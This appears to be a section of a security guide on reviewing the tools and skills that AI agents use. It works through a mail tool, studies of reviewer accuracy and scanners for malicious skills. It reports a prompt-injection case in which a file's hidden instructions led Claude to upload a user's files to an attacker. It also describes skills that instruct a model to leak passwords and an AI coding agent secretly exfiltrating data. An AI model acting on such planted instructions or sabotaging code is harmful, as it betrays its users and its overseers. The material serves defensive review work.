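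The harness sets each tool's tier from the effects the tool uses. Developers can make the tier more cautious but not less, so they can't make a tool look safer by labelling it reversible.

A tool can still do harm even if its changes can be undone and it contacts only permitted hosts. Restoring a file doesn't help if someone has already acted on the altered version, and a permitted host can receive data it should never get. Anthropic learned about the second problem from an outside researcher's report on Claude Cowork, which allowed network traffic to Anthropic's own servers. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the key to an attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. Anthropic concluded that allowing an address also allows every function available there. Its fix checks whose credentials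 each request carries as well as where the request is going. The L3M researchers acknowledge the same weakness in their ranking, which they intend as a guide to where review is worthwhile, not as a measure of harm.

### What it costs to leave out the shell

The L3M researchers also measured how much work a system can do without a shell. They used 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which a system works inside a prepared computing environment and automatic tests grade the result. They chose tasks that worked in their set-up and that Claude Code had finished in a median time of an hour or less in a public run. Every configuration attempted each task three times, with the same model (Claude Opus 5), the same reasoning effort and a 75-minute limit. Their main measure, *pass@3*, is the share of tasks that a configuration solved at least once in three attempts. The other columns are averages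 over successful attempts.

| Configuration | Pass@3 | Model calls | Tokens (millions) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, permissions bypassed | 59.5% | 53.0 | 4.43 | 24.6 |
| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% | 53.2 | 7.70 | 25.4 |
| L3M without a shell | 27.0% | 53.3 | 7.74 | 21.6 |
| L3M without a shell or agent-written tools | 24.3% | 41.5 | 6.17 | 24.5 |

The agent-written tools are small programs that the system writes for itself and that L3M runs only within the permissions the system already has.

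The researchers conclude, based on the fall in score from 41.7% to 27.0%, that tame tools alone can do about two thirds of what the shell delivers on these tasks. Tame tools look worse when measured by successful attempts, which fell from 34 to 18, just over half the original number. The benefit of agent-written tools is very uncertain, because the scores of 27.0% and 24.3% differ by only one task (10 of 37 versus 9). The results also contain a small inconsistency that the paper doesn't explain, as 41.7% matches 15 tasks out of 36 but no whole number out of 37.

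Claude Code and L3M with a shell could both run shell commands, so the gap between their scores doesn't measure how much performance drops without a shell. Claude Code's shell could also reach the network, which L3M's standard shell tool cannot. The researchers had not yet tuned L3M's instructions, tool descriptions or handling of long conversations, and they present the scores as a first measurement, not the best L3M can do. They also warn that 37 tasks are too few for differences of about one percentage point to mean anything.

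That warning applies to their test of a compromise, in which the system keeps the shell but a second model reviews each command. Pass@3 was 40.5% when the harness automatically approved commands the models still disagreed on, and 43.2% when it rejected them. The success rate changed little, but review added about 85% more model calls per attempt.

Terminal-Bench consists of the kind of technical work where a shell is most useful. An assistant that answers questions about invoices would probably lose much less by giving up its shell.

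### A new list for the accounts assistant

For the firm's five tools, the inventory might look like this:

| Tool | Reads | Changes | Sends | Runs | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| read_file | Files in one folder | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Keep |
| query_ledger | Ledger entries | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Keep, with a read-only database account |
| send_email | Nothing | Nothing | Any text to any address | Nothing | Keep |
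| fetch_page | Web pages | Nothing | The web address it requests | Scripts in the page, if it uses a browser | Keep a text-only version for suppliers' sites |
| run_script | Whatever the sandbox exposes | Whatever the sandbox permits | Whatever the sandbox permits | Any script | Replace |

The developer looks through a month of logs and finds that nearly every script added up ledger entries for one supplier or one month. She replaces run_script with ledger_report, which accepts a supplier, two dates and one of three report types: total paid, total owed or invoices overdue. The tool does the arithmetic in code she wrote and reads the ledger through the same read-only account as query_ledger. A reviewer can now work out everything the tool could return. But the assistant can't answer a question that needs a different calculation, such as how late the firm usually pays Harlow Paper, until the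 developer adds a fourth report type and someone reviews it.

She then checks whether any other tool can still run a program. The version of fetch_page she had planned to use opens each page in a browser, which would run any scripts on the page. She instead chooses a version that only downloads text, installs it on the firm's own server so she can read its code, and restricts it to the websites of known suppliers.

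The firm could similarly restrict send_email to the addresses in its supplier records, but it leaves the recipient open because the assistant also answers enquiries from new suppliers. The assistant can therefore email any address, and nobody can recall a sent message. By L3M's standard, send_email would be the only wild tool on the new list, so the reviewers should read its code first.

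## Reviewing the source code of one tool

Suppose the firm took send_email from a small open-source package, so the developer who reviews it is reading a stranger's work. She follows seven steps:

1. Obtain the exact source code of the tool and of everything it depends on.
2. Confirm that the program the harness runs comes from that source.
3. Trace every use of files, the network, other programs and credentials.
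4. Compare those uses with the tool description.
5. Read the description as an instruction that the model will follow.
6. Test the tool with unusual inputs.
7. Record the decision and the reasons for it.

### From the source to the running program

The harness will run version 1.4 of the package, which came out months ago, so the developer downloads and reads that release instead of the current code in the public repository. She reads the release's installation script before installing anything, because some packages run their own code during installation.

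Each dependency needs review too, as do its own dependencies, so reviewing a fifteen-line tool can mean reading many thousands of lines. The send_email function uses only modules that come with Python, but its package also lists an outside library for messages with pictures and formatting. The firm sends plain text, so the reviewer removes that feature and drops the library instead of reading it.

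Next she checks that the code she read is the code that will run. Python runs a tool from its source files, so she can compare the content hashes of the installed files with those of the files she read. For a compiled tool, she would have to build it from the source herself and compare her copy with the supplied one, byte by byte. This comparison works only if the build is *reproducible*, meaning that the same source always produces the same bytes. Even a build date inside the program can make two copies built from the same source differ. If the build isn't reproducible, she can use her own copy and discard the supplied one.

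Neither method works for a tool on someone else's server. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes *remote attestation* for such tools, which lets one computer prove to another which program it is running. The server's operator would have to support it.

### Tracing what the code does

Here is the tool, with the description that the harness passes to the model at the top:

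```python
# Description: "Sends an email to a supplier from the firm's address.
# Include any records that support the message."

def send_email(to, subject, body):
    msg = EmailMessage()
    msg["From"] = FIRM_ADDRESS
    msg["To"] = to
    msg["Subject"] = subject
    msg.set_content(body)
    with SMTP_SSL(MAIL_HOST) as server:
        server.login(MAIL_USER, os.environ["MAIL_PASSWORD"])
        server.send_message(msg)
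    log.info("Sent to %s: %s", to, body)
    return "Sent"
```

The first five lines of the function put the message together and affect nothing outside it. The next three connect to the firm's mail server, log in with a password that the harness holds, and send the message. The ninth line writes the recipient and the full text to a log file. She notes that the function uses one network connection, one credential and one file, and runs no other programs. Then she traces each value back to its source. The mail server's address comes from a settings file that the assistant cannot edit, but the recipient, subject and text come straight from the model.

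Adam and colleagues call a tool's interactions with the outside world its *effects*. In their example, a tool called write_file is described only as writing some content to a file, but its code also reports the tool's name and the size of the content to a metrics module. This could leak private information if the user is working on secret code. To find such effects, they mark the library functions that read files, open connections and so on, and then locate every place where the tool calls one. If code bypasses these functions and calls the operating system directly, they either reject it or assume that it could have very broad effects. Their software does this automatically, but a text search is enough for fifteen lines of code. Automated checks can also help with skills. *ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies fixed rules to a package before its first use and gives a model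 read-only access to investigate whatever the rules leave unresolved.

The developer compares what send_email does with its description and finds two discrepancies. The description doesn't mention that the tool logs a copy of every message, which anyone with access to the log file can read. She changes the logging line to record only the recipient and the time. More seriously, the description mentions suppliers, but the code accepts any recipient, so it wouldn't stop an attack through a poisoned invoice.

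She adds two lines at the start of the function:

```python
    if to not in known_supplier_addresses():
        raise ValueError("Recipient is not a known supplier")
```

The new check reads the firm's supplier records, so she adds this access to her list of effects and makes sure that the assistant can't edit the records. The firm had left the recipient open so that the assistant could answer new suppliers, but the bookkeeper will now have to add each new supplier to the records first. Someone who tricks him into adding a false supplier will get past the check. The assistant can also still send one supplier's invoices to another, because the check restricts only who receives a message.

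### Reading the description as an instruction

In the second sentence of the description, the package's author asks the model to include any records that support the message, presumably to be helpful. A model that follows this advice might paste a page of ledger entries into an email that only needed to confirm a payment date. The sentence doesn't change how the code runs, so a reviewer who read only the code would miss the problem. The developer deletes the sentence.

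She also reads the input names and explanations and the error messages, because the model receives these too. She looks for text meant to take priority over other instructions, direct how the model uses a different tool, or make it hide something from the user. A mail tool has no legitimate need for any of these.

Li and colleagues describe a related problem they call *trust inversion*. A reviewer may learn what a skill does by reading its specification, the same text the model will later follow. If an attacker wrote that text, the attacker has supplied both the material under review and the grounds for approving it. The developer therefore relies on the code to establish what send_email does, and reads the description to see how that text might influence the model.

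### Testing unusual inputs

For the tests, the developer connects the tool to a dummy mail server that records messages without delivering them. She tries the original and revised versions with the same recipients:

| Recipient field | Original tool | Revised tool |
|---|---|---|
| A known supplier's address | Sends | Sends |
| A stranger's address | Sends | Refuses |
| A known supplier's address, a comma and a stranger's address | Sends to both | Refuses |
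| A known supplier's name with a stranger's address | Sends to the stranger | Refuses |
| A known supplier's address in capitals | Sends | Refuses |

The comma is easy to miss because the code looks as though it handles one recipient at a time, but Python's mail library accepts several addresses in the same field. If the new check had only tested whether the field *contained* a known address, the stranger would still have received the message. The check also refuses capital letters, which is a nuisance, but she leaves that alone because wrongly refusing an address is the safer mistake.

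Some evidence from AI reviewers suggests that running code helps. *CyberDual* (2026) tested how well AI models catch attacks that other models plant in real software. On one type of attack, Claude Opus 4.8 caught about 70% when it didn't build or run the code and 94% when it ran it. The model chose when to run code, so part of the difference may come from which attacks it chose to test. *CyberDual* also found that, on another type of attack, Claude Sonnet 5 had never looked at any of the planted lines in 38% of the cases it missed.

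### Recording the decision

The developer's record for send_email is short:

The reviewer approved version 1.4 of the mail tool, which sends plain text only, with changes, and recorded the content hashes of the reviewed files. The tool connects to the firm's mail server, uses the mail password, reads supplier records and writes to a log. The changes restrict recipients to known suppliers, leave the message text out of the log and delete the second sentence of the tool's description. The tool can still send any text to any known supplier. The review did not cover Python, its mail library or the mail server.

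The reasons are useful when someone later asks for an exception or reviews an update. A colleague who knows why the recipient check exists is less likely to remove it when a new supplier complains about slow replies. Without the last line, a reader could take "approved" to mean that she had read everything the tool relies on.

### How many flaws reviewers find

The developer found the missing recipient check, but experiments suggest that many reviewers would not have. In a 2013 experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found every confirmed vulnerability, and those with more experience weren't necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones.

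In 2021, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, in *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 participants to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. Of these, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers didn't tell them beforehand that the study was about security, and gave each participant one of two versions. One version placed a user's input directly into a database query, a textbook flaw called SQL injection. Of the 80 participants who got this version, 52 (65%) found the flaw. The other version failed to check how many days of holiday an employee was buying, so an employee could enter a negative number and receive money instead of paying. Only 14 of 66 participants (21%) found this flaw. (The paper's text gives 18%, which doesn't match its own counts.)

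The researchers then warned the participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind. Of the 80 people who had missed it, 60 still didn't find it. The second look was optional, so some may not have tried hard. The missing check in send_email resembles the holiday flaw more than the SQL injection, because the code looks normal and the reviewer has to think of the harmful input.

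Reviewers do better if someone tells them what to look for. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, gave 150 participants a 160-line Java change with two flaws. One wrote users' sensitive details to a log file when an error occurred, and the other protected passwords with an outdated algorithm. The researchers divided the participants into four groups:

| Instructions | Participants | Found the log flaw | Found the password flaw |
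|---|---|---|---|
| None about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security flaws | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The last figure comes from the paper's counts, 28 of 41, although the paper prints 61%. The odds of finding a flaw were about eight times higher in the groups told to look for one. The checklists made no significant further difference, even though both included items about these two flaws and the shorter one left out everything irrelevant to the code. Setting aside time for a security review is therefore probably more important for the firm than writing a long form for it. Expertise may also matter. Two security engineers who tried the task while the researchers were preparing it each found both flaws, but two people are too few to give a rate.

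Participants in these experiments knew they were reviewing code, but developers who build software with an AI system may barely review it. *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026) studied more than 100 people who each worked with one of four AI models that might secretly insert malicious code. According to the RDEL newsletter's summary, *How well can developers detect sabotage from an AI coding agent?*, 107 developers spent five hours building an online shop while the AI system also tried to send synthetic personal data to an outside address. In sessions without an automated monitor, the malicious code ended up in the project 83 times out of 88. Most participants had a background related to security. Their main task was to finish the shop, so the figure doesn't show how often a dedicated reviewer would miss such code. It does suggest that what a developer happens to notice while writing a tool with an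 AI system shouldn't count as a review.

Reviewers may not read code differently when told that AI wrote it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used eye tracking to study practitioners as they reviewed Python code from two popular open-source projects. All the code dated from before ChatGPT, but some participants saw passages labelled as AI-generated. The label led reviewers to spend longer on the code without examining it differently. Huang (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, compared code contributions by people and AI systems. The AI contributions repeated more code from elsewhere in the project, but reviewers' comments on them tended to be more neutral or positive. This suggests that AI-written code can look better than it is, although polite comments don't prove careless review and repetition isn't a security flaw.

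In the earlier illustration, 2% of approved tools had a serious flaw that reviewers had missed. If reviewers miss about half of all serious flaws, as they did in the groups in these experiments that knew to look for them, that would happen when about 4% of the tools they receive have such a flaw. A second reviewer would help. If two people each miss 54% of flaws like the one in the log, and their mistakes are independent, about 29% of those flaws will get past both of them. The real figure is likely to be higher because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

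### Code that the source doesn't show

The developer's record leaves out Python itself, and even perfect reading can't fully close this gap. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained why in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A *compiler* is a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run, and developers often use one version of a compiler to translate the source code of the next.

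Thompson described a two-stage attack on a compiler. First, he changes the compiler's source so that whenever it compiles the program that checks users' passwords, it adds a secret password of his. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this change, so he adds a second one, which makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles a compiler. He compiles this modified source once, installs the result and restores the original source. Compiling the original source with the installed compiler now produces another compromised compiler. The secret password still works, although it no longer appears in any source file.

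In the same way, a compromised version of Python could add a hidden recipient to every email, however carefully the developer had read send_email. Thompson pointed out that an attacker could also hide such a change in other programs that process code, or even in the instructions built into the hardware, where it would be harder still to find. The computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed a defence that uses a second, unrelated compiler. A tester uses it to compile the suspect compiler's source, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the builds are reproducible and the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final program should match the suspect compiler byte for byte. The test misses an attack only if the second compiler contains a matching one. A small firm is unlikely to run this test. In practice it trusts a widely used copy of Python and hopes that any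 tampering would affect enough people for somebody to notice.

An attacker can get malicious code past reviewers without a compromised compiler if users install different files from the ones the reviewers read. In March 2024, the software engineer Andres Freund noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz Utils, a compression package that many Linux systems include. Someone had spent about two years becoming a trusted maintainer of the project and had then hidden a back door in it.

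The harmful code was inside what looked like test files for the compression. The script that extracted it and built it into the program was in the official release archives of two versions but not in the public repository, so a reviewer who read only the repository would have missed the step that activated the attack. Comparing the two would have revealed the script, though the reviewer would still have had to realise what it did. This is why the developer reads the release that she will install. She should also ask about any file that she can't read as text, even if it is only there for testing.

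### What Rice's theorem rules out

No program can correctly determine, for every tool, whether the tool's code could ever email a stranger. This follows from Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns questions about what programs do, as opposed to what their code looks like. If the answer to such a question is yes for some programs and no for others, no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program.

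Suppose a checker could always tell whether a tool would email a stranger. For any program P that sends no email, someone could write a tool that runs P and then emails a stranger. This tool sends the email if and only if P finishes, so the checker could determine whether any such program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs, so the checker cannot exist. These results apply to computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, but for most programs there are too many to check one by one.

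Despite the theorem, people can still settle the question for particular tools. The send_email function has no loops and calls few other functions, so the developer can follow every route through it. The theorem also allows a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", or one that rejects some safe tools to catch every dangerous one. People can avoid the problem by writing tools in a restricted language whose programs are all simple enough to analyse.

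Adam and colleagues show that a cautious checker can reject a tool that is only ever used safely. The location where write_file saves is an input, so an analysis that considers every possible run has to assume that the tool could write anywhere. It would reject the tool even if the model only ever wrote to a permitted folder. They solve this by having the tool's author wrap the line that writes the file in a small sandbox, which checks the location at the moment of writing. The analysis then only has to establish that every write goes through the sandbox. The two lines that the developer added to send_email work similarly. She can't predict which recipients the model will choose, but she can see that the function never reaches the sending step unless the recipient is on the list.

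### Two mail tools with the same code

A reviewer who fully understands a tool's code may still be unable to tell whether it is safe to stop checking the tool's calls. Li and colleagues demonstrate this with a mail skill whose code always sends whatever text the model supplies. The safe and malicious versions have the same code and list of inputs, but different written specifications for composing the text. The safe specification gives a fixed template, while the malicious one includes an instruction to copy a password or access key from the conversation.

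To make the argument precise, they define a leak by comparing two runs of the system that differ only in a secret, such as which password appears in the conversation. Let O₀ and O₁ be the emails that leave through the tool in the two runs. Because a model's output can vary, each is a probability distribution. The tool is safe at level δ if

d(O₀, O₁) ≤ δ

for every context and every pair of secrets, where d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If δ is zero, the emails reveal nothing about the secret.

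Suppose a rule uses the evidence from a review to determine whether the tool's calls still need checking. If the evidence is the same for the safe and malicious versions, the rule has to treat them the same way. If it lets both through unchecked, the malicious version will leak. A rule that never permits a leak above δ must therefore keep the checks for both, so the author of the safe version gets no benefit from having written a safe tool.

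This result depends on several assumptions:

- The rule has to be right about every tool it covers. A firm that accepts a small risk of error can decide differently.
- The decision depends on the tool only through the evidence in question. A firm that trusts a particular publisher is using other evidence, which the result doesn't cover.
- A safe version and a leaking version that produce the same evidence both exist. Whether they do depends partly on the model. If it never copied passwords into emails, whatever the specification asked, this malicious version would be harmless.
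- The attacker can create a situation in which the malicious version leaks more than δ.
- Keeping the checks really does prevent the leak, for example because the harness can refuse the call.
- The rule leaves the system's other routes for sending information as they were.

The assumption about identical evidence is the easiest for a careful reviewer to change. Someone who reads both specifications will probably notice that one asks for a password. Li and colleagues accept this, and show only that reading the specification fails if an attacker can reword it to change what the model does without changing what the reviewer understands. Their argument is therefore strongest against reviews that cover only code. But wording can be ambiguous even without an attacker. One reviewer might see the request to include "any records that support the message" as harmless, while another might see it as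 an invitation to send the ledger.

They also prove that review can be enough in some cases. The checks can safely be removed if the secret affects neither the model's inputs to the tool nor anything that leaves through it, including how often the tool runs. A tool that always sends the same reminder to the same address comes close to meeting this condition. But if the model's decision about when to call it depends on the secret, the timing of the reminders could still reveal something about the secret.

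The revised send_email doesn't meet the condition, because the model still writes the text of every message. With the developer's change, a leaked password could reach only known suppliers. To prevent the leak altogether, something would have to check each message before it is sent.

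## Reviewing tools in large numbers

The developer could review send_email quickly because it has fifteen lines and she removed its only outside library. A large company might have 1,000 tools of 800 lines each. At 300 lines an hour, one reviewer would need about 2,670 hours to read them all once. If 60 lines of each tool change every month, the reviewer would have another 720,000 lines to read each year, which would take 2,400 hours.

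The reading speed is an assumption. At 150 lines an hour, both totals would double, and they would double again if two people read every tool independently. If a full-time reviewer spends 1,600 hours a year reading code, the updates alone would require one and a half reviewers at 300 lines an hour.

Public collections are much larger. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1.6 million skills on one marketplace, SkillsMP, and more than 64,000 on another, ClawHub. Daily submissions to the major marketplaces rose from under 50 to over 500 within weeks. Many listings are probably copies, but spending even ten minutes reviewing each SkillsMP listing would take about 267,000 hours. The public MCP registry is smaller, with 21,643 servers in Kraishan's August 2026 count, but one server can offer many tools.

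### More code and fewer human reviews

AI systems add to this workload because they also write code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company whose management told developers to double their output using AI. The share of pull requests (proposed code changes) reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviewers did not get faster, and the company kept pace by letting more pull requests skip human review.

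The remaining human reviews don't look careless. After the order, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance. But the study covers only one company, and a comment doesn't show that the reviewer found a flaw.

Public projects show a less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source repositories for AI research. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, regular contributors increased the amount of code they submitted by a median of 183%. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor. The clearest drop was in reviews of changes by "fleet operators", presumably people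 who run many AI agents at once. Other people reviewed about half of fleet operators' changes in early 2024, but later reviewed less than 30%.

Developers disagree about whether this is a problem. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), some see human review as the bottleneck that keeps AI from making software development more productive, while others think people must remain accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM takes the first view to its extreme by telling its AI agents, "Code must not be reviewed by humans." A company that follows the rule on source review can't skip human review, so it can only look for ways to shorten the reading.

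### Scanners and unfamiliar skills

A program can pick out the suspicious tools so that people read only those. *Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works for skills. It combined 13 public collections, removed duplicates and left out 34 skills that some collections had labelled malicious and others harmless. This left 9,740 skills, 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless.

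The researchers trained simple text classifiers on some of these skills and tested them on the rest. The best one scores a skill by the words in its main instruction file, giving more weight to words that are rare in other skills. They divided the skills in three ways:

| How they divided the skills | What the test measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Performance on skills much like those in training | 0.932 |
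| With similar malicious skills kept on the same side | Performance on malicious skills built differently | 0.916 |
| With three whole collections held back | Performance on skills from unfamiliar sources | 0.665 |

The score, macro-F1, measures both how many of the skills in each group the classifier finds and how many of its labels are correct. A perfect classifier scores 1. The small drop in the second row suggests that the classifier wasn't just recognising variants of malicious skills it had already seen. The much larger drop in the third row came mainly from false alarms. On the unfamiliar collections, the classifier still detected 95.6% of malicious skills, but it flagged 340 of the 545 harmless ones (62.4%), compared with 9.4% on the random split.

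Most of these false alarms (293 of 340) came from one collection, so another unfamiliar source might produce far fewer. Balancing the training data lowered the false-alarm rate to 43.3%. That is still a serious problem for a company, because its own tools are also an unfamiliar source.

Wang and colleagues ran three ready-made scanners on the same held-back skills. Cisco's scanner detected 2.5% of the malicious skills and flagged 1.1% of the harmless ones. SkillSpector detected none of the malicious skills and flagged 0.55% of the harmless ones. SkillFortify detected 25.3% of the malicious skills but flagged 49.9% of the harmless ones, about twice the rate. These results may understate what the scanners can do, because the scanners received only each skill's main file, not its scripts, and SkillSpector ran with its language model turned off.

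### Why most flags are false alarms

More than three quarters of the skills in the benchmark are malicious. The share in a real collection is far lower, so false alarms matter more. Suppose 100 of 10,000 skills are malicious. The text classifier flags about 96 of them, but it also flags 62.4% of the 9,900 harmless skills, or about 6,180. Reviewers therefore receive about 6,270 flagged skills, of which 1.5% are malicious. They can skip the other 3,730 or so, about four of which are malicious.

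In general, if a share p of the skills is malicious, and a scanner flags a share r of the malicious skills and a share f of the harmless ones, the malicious share of its flags is

rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

When p is 1%, f must be below about 1% for even half the flagged skills to be malicious, however good the detection rate is. But a low false-alarm rate isn't enough by itself. At the rates from this test, Cisco's scanner would flag about 111 of the 10,000 skills. Only two or three of those would be malicious, and the scanner would miss about 97 malicious skills.

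The share of skills that are malicious is uncertain. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, confirmed 76 malicious skills among 3,984, or 1.9%, but did not have time to check everything their scanner had flagged. They work for Snyk, which develops such scanners. Another scan, of 134,934 skills, led to 131 confirmed cases, or 0.1%. Both figures depend on what each scanner could find as well as on how many skills were malicious. If the share is 0.1%, about one in 650 of the text classifier's flags would point to a malicious skill.

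### What people found in 359 flagged skills

The larger scan comes from Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*. They assumed that a malicious instruction can work only if it attracts the model's *attention*, the internal weights that determine how strongly each part of a text affects the processing of other parts. Their method works as follows:

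1. A program divides the skill into headings, paragraphs, code blocks and other natural units.
2. A small language model reads the whole skill, and the program keeps the five passages that attracted the most attention.
3. A larger model judges how likely each of these passages is to contain a malicious instruction.
4. The program flags the skill if the highest of the five ratings exceeds a threshold.

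The method is cheap because the larger model never reads most of each skill. Scanning all 134,934 skills cost an estimated $34 in fees for that model, compared with about $76 if it had read every skill in full. The researchers set a strict threshold because people would have to check every flag.

Two people with three and five years of experience in computer security then reviewed 359 flagged skills. They classed 131 as malicious, 80 as offensive or dual-use (such as tools for testing a system's defences) and 27 as false alarms. The remaining 121 were still in dispute after both reviews.

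The paper reports a precision (the share of flags that were correct) of 83%, or 131 out of 158, which leaves out both the dual-use skills and the disputed ones. Confirmed malicious skills made up only 36% of all 359 skills. If every disputed skill turned out to be harmless, precision without the dual-use skills would be 47%. For a company planning its reviews, the disputes may matter more than the false alarms. Two trained people read each skill in full and still couldn't settle a third of the cases, so more reading time alone wouldn't have solved the problem.

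Nobody knows how many malicious skills the scan missed, because the reviewers looked only at flagged ones. The attention method found 109 of the 131 confirmed cases, and the larger model found the other 22 by reading the skills in full. More than half of those 22 contained a one-line installer that the program hadn't separated from the surrounding text. In an earlier laboratory test, the attention method caught only 11 of 21 skills with planted instructions, though it raised no false alarms.

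### Reading the riskiest tools first

A company can have its people read the tools that could do the most harm, whoever wrote them, instead of looking for malicious ones. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a language model read 6,309 skills from two marketplaces and list what each could do, such as run shell commands or use passwords. They then rated each skill separately for signs of malice and for *exposure*, meaning how serious the consequences of its access could be.

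The scan judged 206 skills malicious and 132 suspicious. A total of 1,621 skills had high or critical exposure, and four in five of those showed no sign of malice that reached the threshold. People who looked only for malice would therefore leave most of these skills unread. Reading only the skills with high or critical exposure would cover 26% of the collection, including every skill the scan judged malicious. For the company with 1,000 tools, reading 26% of them would take about 690 hours instead of 2,670, if the risky tools are not longer than the others.

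Nobody would then read the remaining tools, and their low ratings might be wrong. At least 1,250 skills received an exposure score of zero although they had at least one of the more powerful kinds of access. The verdicts on malice also varied somewhat between scans. When Pandey and colleagues scanned 89 skills again, 84% got the same verdict.

Reading a random sample of the lower-risk tools is a useful check. The researchers checked for malice this way, reading in full 140 of the 5,971 skills that the scan had cleared, and found no missed threats. This is encouraging, but it shows with 95% confidence only that at most about 2.1% of the cleared skills were malicious, so as many as 126 malicious ones could remain. To lower that limit to 1%, people would have to read about 300 skills and again find no threats.

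Ranking tools one by one also misses harm that two tools can do together. A tool that reads private files and another that fetches web pages might each get a low risk rating, but a system with both can send a file's contents to a stranger by including them in a web address.

### Sharing reviews through a directory

Many companies use the same public tools, so they could share the work. If 100 companies relied on one review of the same 1,000 tools, each company's share of the first reading would be about 27 hours. This saves time only if somebody does the review, which does not happen for every directory. When Beurer-Kellner and colleagues published their report, people could still install 8 of the 76 malicious skills from ClawHub.

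They recommend that directories block any skill with a critical warning until a person has reviewed it. In their scan, this would have blocked 534 of the 3,984 skills, or 13.4%. Reviewing those would take far less reading than reviewing the whole collection, but the directory would also have to review newly flagged skills as they arrived. The same scanner raised no critical warnings on the 100 most-used skills in another directory, skills.sh.

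Popularity is still a poor substitute for review. Download counts are easy to inflate, and several malicious skills had high counts before they were removed. Pandey and colleagues divided skills on SkillsMP into three groups by popularity and found signs of malice in 5.8% of the least popular group, 7.4% of the middle group and 6.6% of the most popular group. They deliberately left the most popular skills out of the study, so this doesn't contradict the clean result for the top 100 on skills.sh.

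A directory's reviewers can't read a company's private tools or know how the company will use the public ones. They might reasonably approve a mail tool that can send to any address, while the accounts firm needs one that sends only to known suppliers. They also can't review instructions that a skill downloads later. About 2.9% of ClawHub's skills depended on outside addresses in ways that could let somebody else control what the system did. For example, a skill for Moltbook, a website for AI agents, told agents to check every few hours for a new version of its instructions and install it. Whoever runs the site could change what those agents do without submitting anything to the directory. If the reviewers overlook a flaw, it affects every company that relies on their review.

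### AI reviewers

A language model can read a skill's instructions and scripts together and assess whether the scripts fit the stated purpose. Guo and colleagues compared language-model reviewers with scanners that use fixed rules or lists of known malware, testing them on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. They generated most of the malicious skills themselves and kept only those that did the intended harm when an AI system used them in a sandbox.

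The last two columns apply the measured rates to the earlier example of 100 malicious skills among 10,000.

| Reviewer | Malicious skills detected | Harmless skills flagged | Flags among 10,000 | Share of flags that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% | 2,417 | 4.1% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% | 3,719 | 2.5% |
| AI-Infra-Guard, which uses a language model | 86.6% | 15.5% | 1,621 | 5.3% |
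| Cisco, fixed rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% | 986 | 3.6% |
| VirusTotal, a malware-checking service | 21.6% | 0.1% | 32 | 69% |

Sentry's AI reviewer would miss only about two of the 100 malicious skills, but people would still have to read nearly a quarter of the collection. VirusTotal's list would be short and mostly malicious, but it would miss 78 of the 100. The AI reviewers raise more false alarms because harmless skills also install programs, run commands and ask for passwords, and whether such a step is suspicious depends on what the skill is for.

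Malicious instructions were harder to detect than malicious code. AI-Infra-Guard found 99.2% of the attacks that relied on code but 74.8% of those that relied on instructions alone. It caught only 35.8% of the skills designed to put biased or false content into a system's answers. Such a skill could make the accounts assistant report a disputed invoice as settled.

A buyer can learn little from a single detection rate, because the rate varies so much between tests. Cisco's scanner found 2.5% of malicious skills in the test by Wang and colleagues, 15% in a small sample that Etteib and colleagues had reviewed, and 36% or 93% here, depending on whether its language model was on. VirusTotal's rate rose from 21.6% to 87.9% when Guo and colleagues counted only the 703 malicious skills they had collected from public sources. Two accounts had published 81% of those, and most of them delivered malware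 of a kind that VirusTotal detects well. A company would learn more by planting some flaws in its own tools and testing the scanner on them.

A company that uses an AI reviewer still follows the first rule if the reviewer only sets the order in which people read the tools, because people will eventually read them all. If the reviewer also approves the tools it doesn't flag, no person has reviewed those tools, and the company is relying on the judgement of a model similar to the one it wants to contain.

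### Reading a tool's permissions instead of its code

Reviewers could read much less if each tool came with a short list of what it can do and something guaranteed that the list was accurate. Skills have a similar field, in which the author can name tools the skill will use. Pandey and colleagues found that only 770 of 6,061 skills filled it in, and 59% of those understated what the skill could do. Nothing checks the field against the skill's contents, and the field doesn't restrict the skill. In at least one major system, naming a tool there only lets the skill use it without asking the user for confirmation.

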